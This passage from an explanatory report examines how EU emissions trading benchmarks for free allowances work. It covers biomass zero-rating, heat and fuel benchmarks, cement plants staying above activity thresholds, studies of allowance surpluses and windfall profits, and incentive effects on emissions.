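| Aromatics (per CO2 weighted tonne) | 0.0072 | 0.0116 | 0.0232 |
| Synthesis gas | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.190 |
| Soda ash | 0.789 | 0.748 | 1.122 |

An average that is too low costs every plant making the product some free allowances, unless a legal bound sets the value.

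### Biomass counts as zero

The system counts carbon dioxide from wood, straw and other biomass as zero. According to Commission answers reposted in WTO Center's *How should emissions resulting from the use of biomass be accounted for?*, biomass burned as fuel gets this treatment only if it meets the sustainability criteria in the EU's Renewable Energy Directive. Biomass used as a raw material, such as charcoal in a blast furnace, always counts as zero.

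Burning wood releases about 112 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule, more than coal does. The usual justification for counting none of it is that growing trees take the carbon back out of the air, and that countries report the loss of forests separately in their climate accounts.

Under this rule, a wood boiler that wastes 30 percent of its fuel has an emission intensity of zero, so it ranks ahead of one of the best gas boilers on the heat curve, which emits 59 tonnes per terajoule of heat at 95 percent efficiency. The median heat user emitted 60.9 tonnes in 2016-2017, the same as a gas boiler at 92 percent efficiency. The median for the fuel benchmark was 56.1, exactly the figure for natural gas. It therefore seems that the typical plant burned gas fairly efficiently and the best tenth used something else.

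Kraft pulp mills dissolve wood in chemicals and burn the leftover liquor and bark, so they can run on almost no fossil fuel. The best tenth of short-fibre mills averaged 0.000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne of pulp in 2016-2017.

Counting biomass emissions as zero favours the plants that burn it. At €80 an allowance, a wood-fired factory receives about €2,500 of allowances for each terajoule of heat and needs almost none of them, while the 95 percent efficient gas boiler gets about half of what it needs. This rewards the cleaner plant if you accept the zero rating, but otherwise it penalises efficient gas users in favour of plants that may emit more.

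### Can the other plants copy them?

In February 2026, associations from 14 industries argued that most plants can't switch to biomass. Their position paper, *ETS Fallback Benchmarks* (2026), describes biomass as scarce and unevenly spread. The EU is already a net importer of it, and its overall share rose only from 7.4 to 10.8 percent between 2013 and 2023. Air quality rules in some regions prevent factories from burning solid biomass. Biomass also can't produce gases hotter than 1,100°C, and it can contaminate the product.

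The other top plants on the heat curve also depend on their circumstances. Some generate heat and electricity together, and others buy heat that chemical processes give off anyway. The associations call the plants that set the benchmark "likely statistical outliers", mostly small energy users. In Britain, where the carbon market largely mirrors the EU's, the Chemical Industries Association also objects that most sites have none of these options.

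The best tenth of heat sub-installations numbers about 635, which seems too many to call outliers. It is harder to check whether they are small. Across the whole heat curve, larger users were somewhat cleaner than smaller ones, since the average was 76.8 tonnes when weighted by heat use and 83.7 unweighted, but these averages don't show how large the best tenth were.

The 1,100°C limit matters less for the heat benchmark than for the fuel benchmark. The heat benchmark covers heat that plants can meter, mostly steam and hot water, and a wood boiler can make both. The fuel benchmark covers directly fired kilns and furnaces, some of which need hotter gas. The supply shortage affects both benchmarks.

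A fuel-neutral benchmark is supposed to reward plants that use less carbon, however they manage it, and Article 10a itself mentions biomass. The European Commission also pointed out that benchmarks "are no regulatory limits", so a ceramics maker that can't get wood breaks no rule by burning gas, but it does have to buy more allowances.

This is a good argument for giving all plants the same benchmark, but it doesn't support any particular level. A factory that replaces a gas boiler with a wood boiler needs 62.3 fewer allowances per terajoule, whatever the benchmark. Raising the heat benchmark back to 62.3 would double the free allowances of wood users who need none, and leave fewer for governments to auction.

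The associations' argument is about carbon leakage. A plant that can't switch now pays for about half its emissions, while its foreign competitors may pay for none. The emissions of a sawmill's wood boiler are a poor guide to how much help that plant needs to stay in Europe. But a benchmark set to provide that help would no longer reflect what the best plants achieve.

Czechia, Greece, Poland and Romania took the associations' side in a May 2026 note to ministers, the Council of the EU's *Impact of the EU ETS on Energy-Intensive Industries* (2026). They wrote that the ten percent method no longer reflects what is physically possible. They suggest, among other alternatives, using the top tenth by production capacity instead of by number of plants. If the leaders are small, a tenth of capacity would include more plants and give a higher average. They also suggest deriving the value from an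 efficient gas system, as the Commission did in 2011 to get 62.3.

### Heat users that waste less

Sandbag (2026), in its response to the Commission's consultation, agrees that zero-rated biomass drove the heat and fuel averages down, but it wants the system to count biomass emissions and opposes simply raising the benchmarks to compensate. It would replace the heat and fuel benchmarks with benchmarks per tonne of products such as sugar and refractory ceramics.

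The heat benchmark does not show what the best plants achieve because it allocates allowances by energy used. Suppose two sugar factories have identical gas boilers, but one needs 4 terajoules to make 1,000 tonnes of sugar and the other needs 6. Both emit 62.3 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, so they rank equally on the curve.

| | Careful factory | Wasteful factory |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per 1,000 tonnes of sugar | 249 tonnes | 374 tonnes |
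| Free allowances | 125 | 187 |
| Allowances to buy | 124 | 187 |

The wasteful factory gets 50% more free allowances than the cleaner one. It still pays more overall, but the public covers half the cost of its extra emissions. Here the error penalises the cleaner plant, because the heat benchmark covers the boiler but not the sugar made with its heat.

In May 2026 the European Commission promised separate heat and fuel benchmarks for individual sectors. Sandbag welcomed the idea of new benchmarks but objected that these would still reward energy use. The July proposal on heat and fuel didn't include the promised sector benchmarks.

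### Selling heat and emitting less than nothing

When a plant sold heat, the Commission subtracted 53.3 tonnes of emissions per terajoule in the first revision and 40.5 in the second, the same standard figures it applied to purchased heat of unclear origin. The system counts far lower emissions for heat made from bark, so the deduction can exceed everything the plant emitted.

Suppose a mill makes 100,000 tonnes of pulp, emits 5,000 tonnes from fossil fuel and sells 100 terajoules to a neighbour. Under the first figure, its emissions are 5,000 − 5,330 = −330 tonnes, and the European Commission sets the emission intensity to zero when the result is negative. Under the second figure, the same mill's emissions are 950 tonnes, or about 0.01 tonnes per tonne of pulp.

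This may be why the average for long-fibre kraft pulp rose from 0.001 to 0.046. For a mill that sells 3.5 terajoules per 1,000 tonnes of pulp, a hypothetical but plausible amount, the lower deduction adds 0.045 to its intensity. In the regulation, the Commission gave no reason for the rise. If the average had stayed at 0.001, the limit on cuts would have put the benchmark at 0.030 instead of 0.040, so every long-fibre mill now receives a third more free allowances than it would have.

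The deduction makes a mill that can sell its heat look cleaner than an equally clean mill with no buyer. The buyer's reported emissions don't necessarily correct this. If the buyer can show that the heat came from bark, the heat presumably adds almost nothing to its emissions, and the two plants together appear to emit about 40 tonnes less per terajoule than they did. Setting negative results to zero limits how much this distorts the average.

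The 14 industries raise another problem with heat sales. A plant's free allowances for heat it sells to a town depend on the heat benchmark, so lowering the benchmark weakens the incentive to recover waste heat. At the 30 percent rate for district heating, a plant received about 1,420 free allowances for 100 terajoules in 2025 and receives 936 now.

### A new definition, a new set of leaders

Until 2025 the iron ore benchmark covered only sinter. To encourage low-carbon techniques, the European Commission's 2024 regulation extended the benchmark to other ways of binding fine ore into lumps and renamed the product agglomerated iron ore. The average for the top ten percent of installations then fell by 85 percent, from 0.163 to 0.024.

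The newcomers are probably pellet plants, which bake ore into small balls, because sinter plants didn't become that clean in five years. Some pellet plants use magnetite, an ore that gives off heat as it oxidises and so needs little fuel.

If the average had stayed at 0.163, the revision formula would have given a benchmark of about 0.160. The new average instead triggers the maximum cut, which sets the benchmark at 0.086. For a sinter plant making four million tonnes a year, the difference is about 295,000 allowances, worth nearly €24 million at €80 each, before the CBAM factor. A plant still emitting at the 2016-2017 median of 0.242 would now get 36 percent of the allowances it needs.

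Whether this is an error depends on how far pellets can replace sinter. To the extent that a blast furnace can use either, the old average left out a cleaner way of making the same thing, and the new one is more accurate. But steelworks also use their sinter plants to recycle dust and scale, which they would otherwise have to treat. The new definition favours the cleaner product, but the best sinter plants lose as much per tonne as the worst.

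For hot metal, the directive prevents such a change by excluding direct reduction plants from the average. Sandbag cites an estimate from the Commission's research centre that direct reduction in the EU emits 0.39 tonnes per tonne. At a benchmark of 1.248, such a plant receives 0.858 more allowances per tonne than it needs, worth about €69. Sandbag calls this a windfall, though a steelmaker paying for a costly new plant might not consider it excessive.

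### Values that follow another product

The aromatics benchmark is exactly twice the average for the best plants, and the benchmark for synthesis gas (a mixture of hydrogen and carbon monoxide) is 95 times the average for its best plants. The law requires both benchmarks to be cut at the same rate as the refinery benchmark. Based on their own plants' data, both would have been cut by the maximum allowed. The link to refineries leaves them about 57 percent higher than that.

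This error favours the plants, and the cleanest ones have the most free allowances left over. For synthesis gas, the 2021 benchmark of 0.187 was close to the median plant's 0.197, so "best ten percent" is a poor description of it. The amounts are small, about 1.5 million free allowances for both products in 2021.

Breaking such a link doesn't automatically produce a better benchmark, as hydrogen shows. The chemistry of making hydrogen from natural gas releases at least 5.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of hydrogen, but the best tenth of plants averaged 4.09 in 2016-2017. Some of them must have been doing something else, such as recovering hydrogen from waste gas or selling carbon monoxide along with it, so that part of the carbon left in the product. The low figure did no harm because the hydrogen benchmark was linked to the refinery one. By 2021-2022 the average had doubled to 8.24,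 which looks more like the figure for a good conventional plant, and this average now determines the benchmark.

### Plants left off the curve

The Commission leaves plants that trade half-finished products out of the average. These plants would often look cleaner than they are. For example, the hot metal benchmark covers emissions from the blast furnace through to cast steel, but divides them by tonnes of liquid iron. Suppose a steelworks emits 1.45 tonnes per tonne of iron, of which 0.10 comes from the later steps. If it sold its iron to another steelmaker instead of making steel itself, its intensity would fall to 1.35, close to the best tenth's 1.331, even though its furnace was the same. A plant that buys a half-finished product also looks too clean, because the emissions from making that product are counted in the seller's figures.

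So leaving these plants out generally raises the average, and protects plants that do all the work themselves.

Phenol and acetone, which are made together in one process, share a benchmark that may show how much excluding one plant can matter when there are few to rank. Only seven sub-installations used the benchmark in 2016-2017, so its best tenth is a single plant. Argus reported that a draft of April 2026 raised the value by 26.6 percent from the previous internal figure, to 0.219 allowances per tonne. The earlier figure of 0.173 implies a best plant at about 0.201, while the final average was 0.233. The 2026 regulation names phenol and acetone among the products for which the Commission excluded plants, and the 2021 account did not. It seems likely that the Commission dropped one plant late on and the next cleanest took its place. For an industry making about 3.8 million tonnes a year,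 the difference between the two benchmark values comes to about 170,000 allowances a year, worth €14 million at €80 each.

### The soda ash correction

The benchmark for soda ash, which is used mostly to make glass, is 50 percent above the average of its best plants because it counts some carbon dioxide that the average leaves out. The ordinary formula turns the average of 0.748 into about 0.707. The European Commission then added roughly 0.415 to cover the extra carbon dioxide, which the system counts because legislators revised the definition of "emissions" in 2023.

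The addition equals the carbon dioxide chemically bound in soda ash, which is 0.415 tonnes per tonne. Soda ash takes up this carbon dioxide from the gas during production and releases it later, for example when a glassmaker melts the soda ash. Every plant's counted emissions rise by this amount for each tonne it makes, however efficient it is, and the extra allowances offset this increase.

On the new basis, the best plants average about 1.163, so a benchmark of 1.122 is slightly strict, like most others. The correction favours neither cleaner nor dirtier plants. But the order of the calculation mattered, because if the Commission had applied the reduction rate to the 0.415 as well, it would have required plants to reduce a quantity that chemistry fixes.

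### Emissions on someone else's site

For most products, the benchmark counts only fuel burned for the product, not electricity. Mechanical pulp is an extreme case, because mills make it by grinding wood with electric motors, which takes around two megawatt-hours a tonne. At the EU average of 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, that electricity causes 0.6 tonnes of emissions per tonne of pulp. The benchmark leaves these out, and its best plants average zero. Grinding also produces steam that a mill can pass on to its paper machines, so the deduction for heat applies as well.

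A plant can therefore move up the curve by replacing gas with electricity. Suppose a brickworks emits 0.100 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of brick and switches half its heating to electric heaters that use 0.22 megawatt-hours. Its counted intensity falls to 0.050, but the total including the power station's emissions rises to about 0.117. The switch would lower that total on a grid that emits less than about 0.22 tonnes per megawatt-hour, as some member states' grids already do. Power stations must hold allowances for what they emit, so the cap still limits total emissions, but the ranking is skewed towards plants that buy power. The published curves do not name plants or show their electricity purchases, so it is unclear how many plants lead their curves this way.

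For 14 products the benchmark includes electricity, which makes the ranking fairer but creates a different mismatch. In 2021 the benchmark for ordinary steel from electric furnaces was 0.215 allowances per tonne, but plants received only about 0.05 after the deduction for electricity. The benchmark is now 0.142 and there is no deduction. Sandbag estimates that free allocation for electric furnaces nearly tripled while the published benchmark fell by a third. The rule is generous to these plants because they must surrender allowances only for what they emit on site.

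Buying in intermediate products is harder to exploit when each has its own benchmark. A steelworks that stops making coke and buys it loses its coke allowances along with the emissions. But separate benchmarks also mean that a company gets no allowances for skipping a step. Sandbag quotes Article 10a's requirement that benchmarks should not depend on the raw material or the process, and notes that steelmakers still receive most of their allowances for processing ore. A company gets 1.248 allowances, less the CBAM reduction, for making a tonne of iron from ore, and about a ninth as many for melting a tonne of scrap.

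## Did cleaner plants receive more of what they needed?

Even a benchmark that misjudges the best plants can reward cleaner ones, because every plant making the product gets the same number of allowances per tonne. But the share of its needs that a plant gets free also depends on which production figure the authorities use. For a plant that makes one product, the share is:

*F* / *E* = (*B* / *e*) × (*H* / *Q*) × *L* × *C*

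*E* is the plant's emissions, *e* is its emission intensity, *Q* is its present production, and the other letters are those of the allocation formula. The first ratio, *B* / *e*, is higher for a cleaner plant. The second, *H* / *Q*, compares past with present production and does not depend on how clean the plant is. If a plant halves its production from the baseline level and its allocation stays the same, its share doubles.

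The EU's public registry records each plant's free allowances and emissions but not its production. Anyone can therefore calculate the share, but separating the two ratios requires estimates or confidential data.

### Surpluses shrank in 2013

Lecourt, Pallière and Sartor (2013), in *Free allocations in EU ETS Phase 3*, were among the first to compare the old and new allocations. They matched preliminary Phase 3 figures from 20 governments with each plant's Phase 2 allowances and emissions. They left out power stations, and also chemicals and non-ferrous metals, because the system had begun to cover more of those two industries' emissions. That left roughly 4,000 industrial plants.

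These plants were due 20.6 percent fewer free allowances a year than in Phase 2, even before the correction factor. The cuts did not fall mainly on the industries with the largest surpluses. Ceramics plants, which had 35 percent more allowances than they needed in 2008, lost 16 percent of their allowances. Steelworks, which had 29 percent more than they needed, lost 13 percent. Refineries, which had been 1 percent short, lost 24 percent.

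Benchmarking ranks plants making the same product, not whole industries, so this doesn't count against it. Most of the redistribution was within industries. Depending on the industry, differences between plants in the same country accounted for 56 to 91 percent of the variation in how much plants gained or lost. In Phase 2 many governments had adjusted allocations to each plant's fuel, so a single benchmark affected competitors in the same country very differently.

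The researchers also estimated how many plants would have to buy allowances, or use up old ones, under two assumptions about emissions.

| | Plants short of allowances in 2008 | Phase 3, if emissions stay at their low 2011 level | Phase 3, if emissions return to the level of the baseline years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement | 22 percent | 24 percent | 83 percent |
| Coke | 24 percent | 25 percent | 63 percent |
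| Iron and steel | 29 percent | 28 percent | 50 percent |
| Pulp and paper | 31 percent | 56 percent | 65 percent |
| Glass | 37 percent | 67 percent | 81 percent |
| Refineries | 41 percent | 59 percent | 77 percent |

The last two columns use the same benchmarks, so if emission intensity didn't change much, the gap between them is mostly due to production. The gap is very large in cement. Whether a typical cement plant had enough free allowances depended far more on how much it produced than on how cleanly it ran its kiln.

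The actual figures for 2013 were closer to the middle column. *Impacts of the Allocation Mechanism Under the Third Phase* (Eichhammer, Friedrichsen and colleagues, 2018) compared free allowances with verified emissions at 2,150 plants in 18 industries. Fifteen of the industries had more free allowances than emissions in 2008, but only six did in 2013, after a 22 percent cut in free allowances from the Phase 2 average.

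About 15 percent of plants lost more than half their allowances, while a quarter received more than before. Among 493 paper mills the median loss was 22 percent, but 18 mills got over ten times their previous allocation. Some of these increases come from a change in who receives the allowances for heat that one plant sells to another, so they are weak evidence of efficiency.

For most combinations of country and industry, a surplus in 2008 was followed by a cut in allocation. The researchers read this as a correction of past over-allocation, which seems fair. But it isn't evidence that allowances moved to cleaner plants. A plant could have had a surplus because its government was generous or because it had cut its emissions since the government fixed its allocation.

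### Did dirtier producers lose more?

Lecourt and colleagues tested this. They had no efficiency data for individual plants, so they compared national industries, such as Polish cement or Finnish paper. Their data covered steel, cement, and pulp and paper, with 41 cases left after they dropped three outliers. They estimated how the change in free allocation from Phase 2 to Phase 3 varied with the carbon content of an industry's fuel, its emissions from chemical processes and its surplus in 2008.

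Industries that burned dirtier fuel lost more of their allocation. In the main version of the model, the coefficient was −0.084 for each additional tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of oil equivalent, with a standard error of 0.036. Coal emits about 1.6 tonnes more than gas on that measure. If the model expresses the change in allocation as a fraction, as the size of the estimates suggests, an industry that ran wholly on coal would lose about 14 percentage points more than one that ran wholly on gas. The margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 25 points.

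An industry whose surplus in 2008 was 10 points larger lost nearly 3 points more. Industries with higher process emissions also seemed to lose more, though this result was weaker.

The researchers conclude that at least 30 percent of the differences between countries fit the two aims of rewarding efficiency and treating countries alike. Treating countries alike seems to have contributed more. Fuel alone explained 8 percent of the variation within industries, and fuel and the 2008 surplus together explained 22 percent.

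The result on fuel also follows almost directly from the allocation rules. If Phase 2 allowances followed past emissions and Phase 3 allowances follow output, an industry with a high emission intensity has to lose more allowances than a cleaner one. The regression is a useful check that governments applied the new rules and that generous Phase 2 allocations didn't hide the effect. But it compares countries, while most of the variation was between plants in the same country.

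### Cement works and paper mills

Stenqvist and Åhman (2016), in *Free allocation in the 3rd EU ETS period*, looked more closely at two industries in Britain, Sweden and France. They chose cement because its plants make much the same product in much the same way, and pulp and paper because its mills differ in products, fuels and layout.

| | Free allowances in 2013 compared with 2012 | Free allowances in 2013 compared with recent emissions |
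|---|---|---|
| Cement, Britain | down 25 percent | 20 percent above |
| Cement, Sweden | down 25 percent | 20 percent below |
| Cement, France | down 18 percent | slightly above |
| Pulp and paper, Britain | down 16 percent | more than half of mills likely to be short |
| Pulp and paper, Sweden | roughly doubled | almost five times as high |
| Pulp and paper, France | down 4 percent | well above, though a third of mills could be short |

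The British figures leave out plants that had closed or dropped out of the system, and the figure for French paper mills covers only those still operating.

Cement plants lost a similar share of their allowances in all three countries. Only Sweden's received fewer than they needed, probably because they were busy, and the figures contain no evidence that their kilns were dirtier. Swedish cement emissions rose by 12 percent between 2005 and 2012, while British output fell by a quarter in four years.

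In paper, the outcomes follow the fuel. Biomass, whose emissions the system counts as zero, supplied about 90 percent of the industry's fuel in Sweden, 50 percent in France and 5 percent in Britain. Stenqvist and Åhman name four causes of the Swedish surplus:

- Benchmark values for paper came from mills that make only one product. Many large Swedish mills are integrated, meaning that they make pulp and paper on the same site and can use steam from the pulping process to dry the paper.
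- The values assumed natural gas as the fuel, while Swedish mills mostly burned bark and pulping waste.
- Several mills sold biomass heat to district heating networks and received free allowances for it.
- Mills whose products had no benchmark of their own, such as kraft paper, received allowances for the heat they used, and they used a lot of biomass heat.

Pulp and paper mills across the EU received 31.5 million free allowances in 2013 and emitted about 27.5 million tonnes, leaving a surplus of about 4 million. Swedish mills received 4.5 million allowances and emitted a little over 0.9 million tonnes, so their surplus of about 3.6 million equalled nearly all of the industry's net surplus. French and other surpluses roughly offset shortages elsewhere.

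By the system's own measure, this rewards clean production. Stenqvist and Åhman note that the Swedish industry is the most carbon-efficient in international comparisons. Its mills began to give up fossil fuels in the 1970s, and since the early 1980s their fossil emissions have fallen by 80 percent while output has grown by half. Benchmarking removed a penalty for this early action. *Impacts of the Allocation Mechanism Under the Third Phase* points out that mills like these had received few allowances under the old method because they emitted so little.

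The size of the reward is harder to defend. Stenqvist and Åhman calculate that the industry's emissions were last as high as its new allocation in the early 1980s. It is hard to see how an allowance granted in 2013 could have influenced a decision that a mill's managers made thirty years earlier, and a mill in a country without large forests could not have made the same choice.

The gains also went mostly to big mills. Sweden's ten largest producers, nine of them integrated, emitted on average only 20 percent of what their free allowances covered in 2013, and some as little as 5 percent. Among the ten smallest, six stand-alone mills were likely to be short of allowances. Part of the gap between large and small reflects real savings from making pulp and paper together, but part arose because the benchmarks described a different kind of mill.

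A surplus of allowances can also be misleading. Some large British mills that make newsprint or packaging paper buy their steam from neighbouring power plants. Since 2013 the mills have received the free allowances for that steam, while the power plants still have to surrender allowances for the emissions. The mills appear to have far more allowances than they need, but the power plants will presumably recover the cost through the price of steam or ask for some of the allowances.

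### Allowances for products that plants no longer made

The European Court of Auditors reports that free allowances exceeded emissions in some sectors even after the Commission introduced benchmarks. It attributes this to poor data behind the first benchmarks and a weak link between a plant's allocation and its production.

Cement fits the second reason. Eichhammer and colleagues found that the sector's free allowances fell by 18 percent from the Phase 2 average, but its surplus relative to emissions was larger in 2013 than in 2008. Builders were buying much less cement after the financial crisis, so emissions had fallen further than the allocation. The Phase 3 rules required authorities to keep using production figures from before the crash.

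*EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) examines how cement companies responded to the thresholds of 50, 25 and 10 percent of historical output, below which a plant lost some or all of its allowances. The thresholds first applied to output in 2012, which determined allocation in 2013.

Staying above a threshold paid well even when an allowance cost only about €8. In the researchers' example, a plant has a historical level of one million tonnes of clinker and would normally make 400,000 in 2012. If it makes 500,000 instead, it keeps allowances worth €2.9 million that it would otherwise lose. Making the extra clinker emits 80,000 tonnes of CO2, which costs €0.64 million. The company gains overall unless it loses more than about €22 on each extra tonne of clinker.

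The researchers studied 246 clinker plants. They couldn't see production directly, so they inferred it from emissions, which track clinker output closely. They estimated what each plant would have made in 2012 without the thresholds, using its past activity, national cement demand, economic growth, and features such as size and coastal location. They ran the estimate 10,000 times to get a margin of error.

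Their clearest evidence is that in countries where demand had collapsed, such as Spain, Greece, Italy and Ireland, an unusual number of plants finished 2012 just above 25 or 50 percent of their historical level. The estimates without thresholds show no such clusters. Of the 117 plants in these countries, 50 should have lost allowances, but only 20 did.

Companies made an estimated 6.4 million tonnes of clinker (95 percent range 2.3 to 10.2 million) that they would not otherwise have made, or 5 percent of EU output. Greek output was 56 percent higher than it would have been, and Spanish output 28 percent higher. The extra clinker caused about 5.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions.

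Companies used it in three ways. They moved production from busier plants to ones just below a threshold, exported clinker, or put more clinker in their cement in place of cheaper and cleaner ingredients such as slag. Using more clinker raised emissions per tonne of cement. Spreading production over several half-idle kilns is also less efficient than closing some and running the rest at full capacity, according to the 2018 study.

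The researchers compared the allowances these plants received with what they would have received under other rules.

| Allocation rule for cement clinker | Free allowances (millions) |
|---|---|
| Historical production, no thresholds | 144.5 |
| Thresholds, if companies had not reacted | 123.2 |
| Thresholds, as companies did react | 138.1 |
| Same benchmark, current production | 98.2 |

Companies therefore got back about 15 million of the 21 million allowances that the thresholds should have taken away. After subtracting the allowances they needed for the extra emissions, they gained 9 million, worth about €72 million. In the published version of the study, Branger and colleagues estimated that the thresholds achieved a cut of 4 percent. Allocation by current output would have achieved 32 percent.

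These totals rely on assumptions that economists could dispute, mainly that cement prices and sales would have been the same under every rule. Standard theory, though, predicts lower prices when allocation follows output. The clusters just above the thresholds don't depend on that assumption, and cement executives consistently confirmed the practice in interviews that three of the four researchers helped conduct.

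### Profits from free allowances

Branger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of profit that people often confuse. A company makes an over-allocation profit by selling allowances it doesn't need. It makes a windfall profit, in the strict sense, from higher prices, as power companies did in Phases 1 and 2. A company can make either kind of profit without the other.

de Bruyn, Juijn and Schep (2021), in *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS 2008-2019*, estimated both kinds for the consultancy CE Delft, along with a third. Companies could partly meet their obligations with international credits that cost less than allowances, and sell the free allowances they saved. The study covers the 15 most carbon-intensive sectors, plus aviation, in 19 countries. For the 15 sectors, CE Delft puts the total at between €30 billion and more than €50 billion. Iron and steel made €11.9-16.1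 billion, refineries €5.9-11.3 billion and cement €7.1-10.3 billion.

The first five of the twelve years fall in Phase 2, before the benchmarks, so the total can't be attributed to benchmarking. Carbon Market Watch, which campaigns against free allocation, commissioned the study, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong. It is hard to measure how much companies passed on to customers, which probably explains much of the wide range.

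Cement shows how uncertain pass-through is. In the interviews, cement executives said they had not raised prices to reflect the value of free allowances. They said they feared losing the allowances if they passed on the cost and no leakage followed. They also wanted to keep customers and market share, and to avoid the attention of competition authorities. They had a reason to give this answer, since a sector that can pass on its costs has a weaker claim to free allowances. Allowance prices were also very low at the time, so there was little to pass on. An earlier study, CE Delft's *Calculation of additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS*, concluded that most of the sectors it examined had passed on at least part of the value.

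Windfall profits do not increase the advantage of cleaner plants. At €80 an allowance, the dirtier of the two cement works from earlier, which emits 0.85 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker, gains about €27 per tonne of clinker if it can pass on half its carbon cost. With the same price rise, the cleaner one, which emits 0.75 tonnes, gains about €35. The cleaner plant's advantage is €8 per tonne of clinker with or without the price rise, but with it both plants profit.

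### Low emissions or old production figures?

The ratios in the formula show how much each source contributed to a plant's share. The table applies the 2013 correction factor of 0.943 to four cases. Two are the cement works above, and the last row combines five large Swedish newsprint mills that Stenqvist and Åhman describe. Those mills emitted a total of 200,000 tonnes in 2012 and received 1.25 million allowances for 2013.

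| | Clean production (*B* / *e*) | Old production figure (*H* / *Q*) | Share of needs received free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner cement works, full output | 1.02 | 1.00 | 96 percent |
| Dirtier cement works, full output | 0.90 | 1.00 | 85 percent |
| Dirtier cement works, 51 percent of past output | 0.90 | 1.96 | 167 percent |
| Five Swedish newsprint mills | about 5 | about 1.3 | 625 percent |

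The split for the newsprint mills is an estimate. It assumes that their output was a quarter lower in 2012 than in 2007, because companies expected a drop of 20 to 30 percent. If output had not yet fallen, low fossil emissions account for the whole surplus. Biomass explains most of the surplus in either case, and the old production figure adds somewhat to it if output had fallen.

In cement, the old production figures mattered much more. Cutting emissions from 0.85 to 0.75 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker, which would take serious investment, raises the share of its needed allowances that a plant receives by 13 percent. Losing half its customers nearly doubles that share, provided the plant stays above the threshold. Clinker plants received 138.1 million allowances for 2013, about 40 million more than the same benchmark would have given them for the output they would otherwise have had.

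That was enough to decide whether the industry had a surplus. If the average plant emitted 0.85 tonnes per tonne, the industry emitted about 114 million tonnes in 2012 and had roughly 24 million allowances to spare. Allocation by current production would have left it about 10 million short, and only the plants that beat the benchmark would have had allowances to sell.

In Phase 3, cleaner plants received a larger share of the allowances they needed than dirtier plants that were similarly busy. But a half-idle dirty plant often did better than a busy clean one.

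The auditors report that national leaders asked in 2014 for allocation to follow production more closely after 2020, to avoid windfall profits. Under the 15 percent rule that followed, the ratio of old to current production can't stay much outside the range from 0.87 to 1.18. A cement works can no longer double the share of its needed allowances that it receives for free by halving production. The Swedish mills lose less from this change because their ample allowances came from clean production.

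## Did benchmark allocation make plants cleaner?

A larger share of free allowances may only reward an owner for something done decades ago, as it did for the Swedish paper mills. It is harder to find out whether benchmarks led anyone to cut emissions. In 2019, near the end of Phase 3, economists expected that benchmarks had led to cuts, but there was still little direct evidence.

The effect of benchmark allocation is hard to measure, partly because every industrial plant moved to the new rules in January 2013, so no group stayed on the old method for comparison. Researchers have instead compared plants that lost many free allowances with plants that lost few. This tests a related question, whether losing free allowances makes a plant cleaner, and theory gives a definite answer to it.

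### What theory predicts

Economists predict that if trading is cheap and the market is competitive, the allowances will end up with the same companies whoever received them at the start, and the companies will meet the cap at the lowest total cost. This prediction, called the independence property, applies the opportunity-cost argument to a whole market. *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (Hahn and Stavins, 2010) traces it to the Coase theorem.

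On this view, the strictness of a benchmark shouldn't affect emissions. Switching from grandfathering to benchmarks should still have helped a little, because it ended grandfathering's penalty for cutting emissions early. In Phase 3 the Commission fixed the benchmark values until 2020, and a plant's emissions did not affect its production figure. An owner who installed a better furnace therefore kept the whole saving.

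The property also depends on owners keeping their allowances if a plant closes, and in the EU they lose them. Suppose a plant earns €5 million a year before carbon costs and emits 100,000 tonnes, which costs €8 million at €80 a tonne. With 90,000 free allowances, worth €7.2 million, it makes €4.2 million a year and stays open. With 30,000, worth €2.4 million, it loses €600,000 a year and probably closes. In either case, its owner would gain €80 by cutting a tonne. A smaller allocation can therefore reduce an industry's emissions by closing plants, without making any plant cleaner.

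Managers also may not behave as the theory assumes. *Benchmark-based allocation in emissions trading systems* (Kuneman, Kardish and colleagues, 2022), a study by ICAP's secretariat, cites research on the endowment effect, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. A manager who is 10,000 allowances short might work harder to cut 10,000 tonnes than one who would have 10,000 to sell after making the same cut, although the money is the same. The study also cites research suggesting that companies may treat the benchmark as a target when allocation follows output.

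If managers respond to the first effect, a shortage of allowances, governments could have achieved the same result by cutting everyone's allocation under the old method. Only the second effect would be due to the benchmarks themselves.

### When the best plants set the next value

The theory also fails in Phase 4, because a company can gain by delaying a project at one of the best plants until after the years whose data set the benchmark. How much this matters depends on how many installations are on the benchmark curve.

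Suppose a company cuts one plant's emission intensity by 0.10 tonnes per tonne of product at the start of 2021 and maintains the cut through 2030. Over those ten years the plant needs 1.00 fewer allowances per tonne of yearly output. If it is the only plant in the best tenth, the top-ten-percent average for 2021-2022 also falls by 0.10, and the formula lowers the 2026-2030 benchmark by 0.10 × 20 / 14, or 0.143. The plant then receives 0.71 fewer allowances per tonne of yearly output over those five years, so it keeps less than a third of its saving. With more plants in the best tenth, each has less influence on the average.

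| Plants in the best tenth | Share of the ten-year saving that the company loses |
|---|---|
| 1 (as for phenol and acetone) | 71 percent |
| 2 | 36 percent |
| 9 (as for refineries) | 8 percent |

The disincentive affects few plants, but they include the ones most likely to try new technology. It could not have done much harm during most of Phase 3, because legislators did not name the data years until 2018.

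Kuneman and colleagues describe a trade-off between keeping a benchmark constant, which gives companies a predictable reward for investing early, and updating it regularly, which stops it from becoming too generous. Most of California's 88 product benchmarks have stayed the same since its program began, and its regulators have no mandate to tighten them.

Updating the production figure also has a drawback. Zoettl (2011), in *Emission Trading Systems and the Optimal Technology Mix*, notes that free allocation based on past output or past emissions can make production inefficient. The heat benchmark shows this clearly because it treats the heat a factory uses as its output. Suppose a factory on the carbon leakage list has a 90 percent efficient gas boiler and in 2021 found a way to use 10 terajoules less heat each year. It emits 623 tonnes less a year, but its median heat use for 2019-2023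 is also 10 terajoules lower. At the present benchmark of 31.2 allowances per terajoule, it has received 312 fewer free allowances a year since 2026, which is half of what it saved. At the original benchmark of 62.3, it would have lost the entire saving.

The cuts to the heat benchmark therefore had the useful side effect of strengthening the incentive to save heat. The November 2026 deal to raise the heat and fuel values again would partly reverse that effect.

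### Power companies that lost everything

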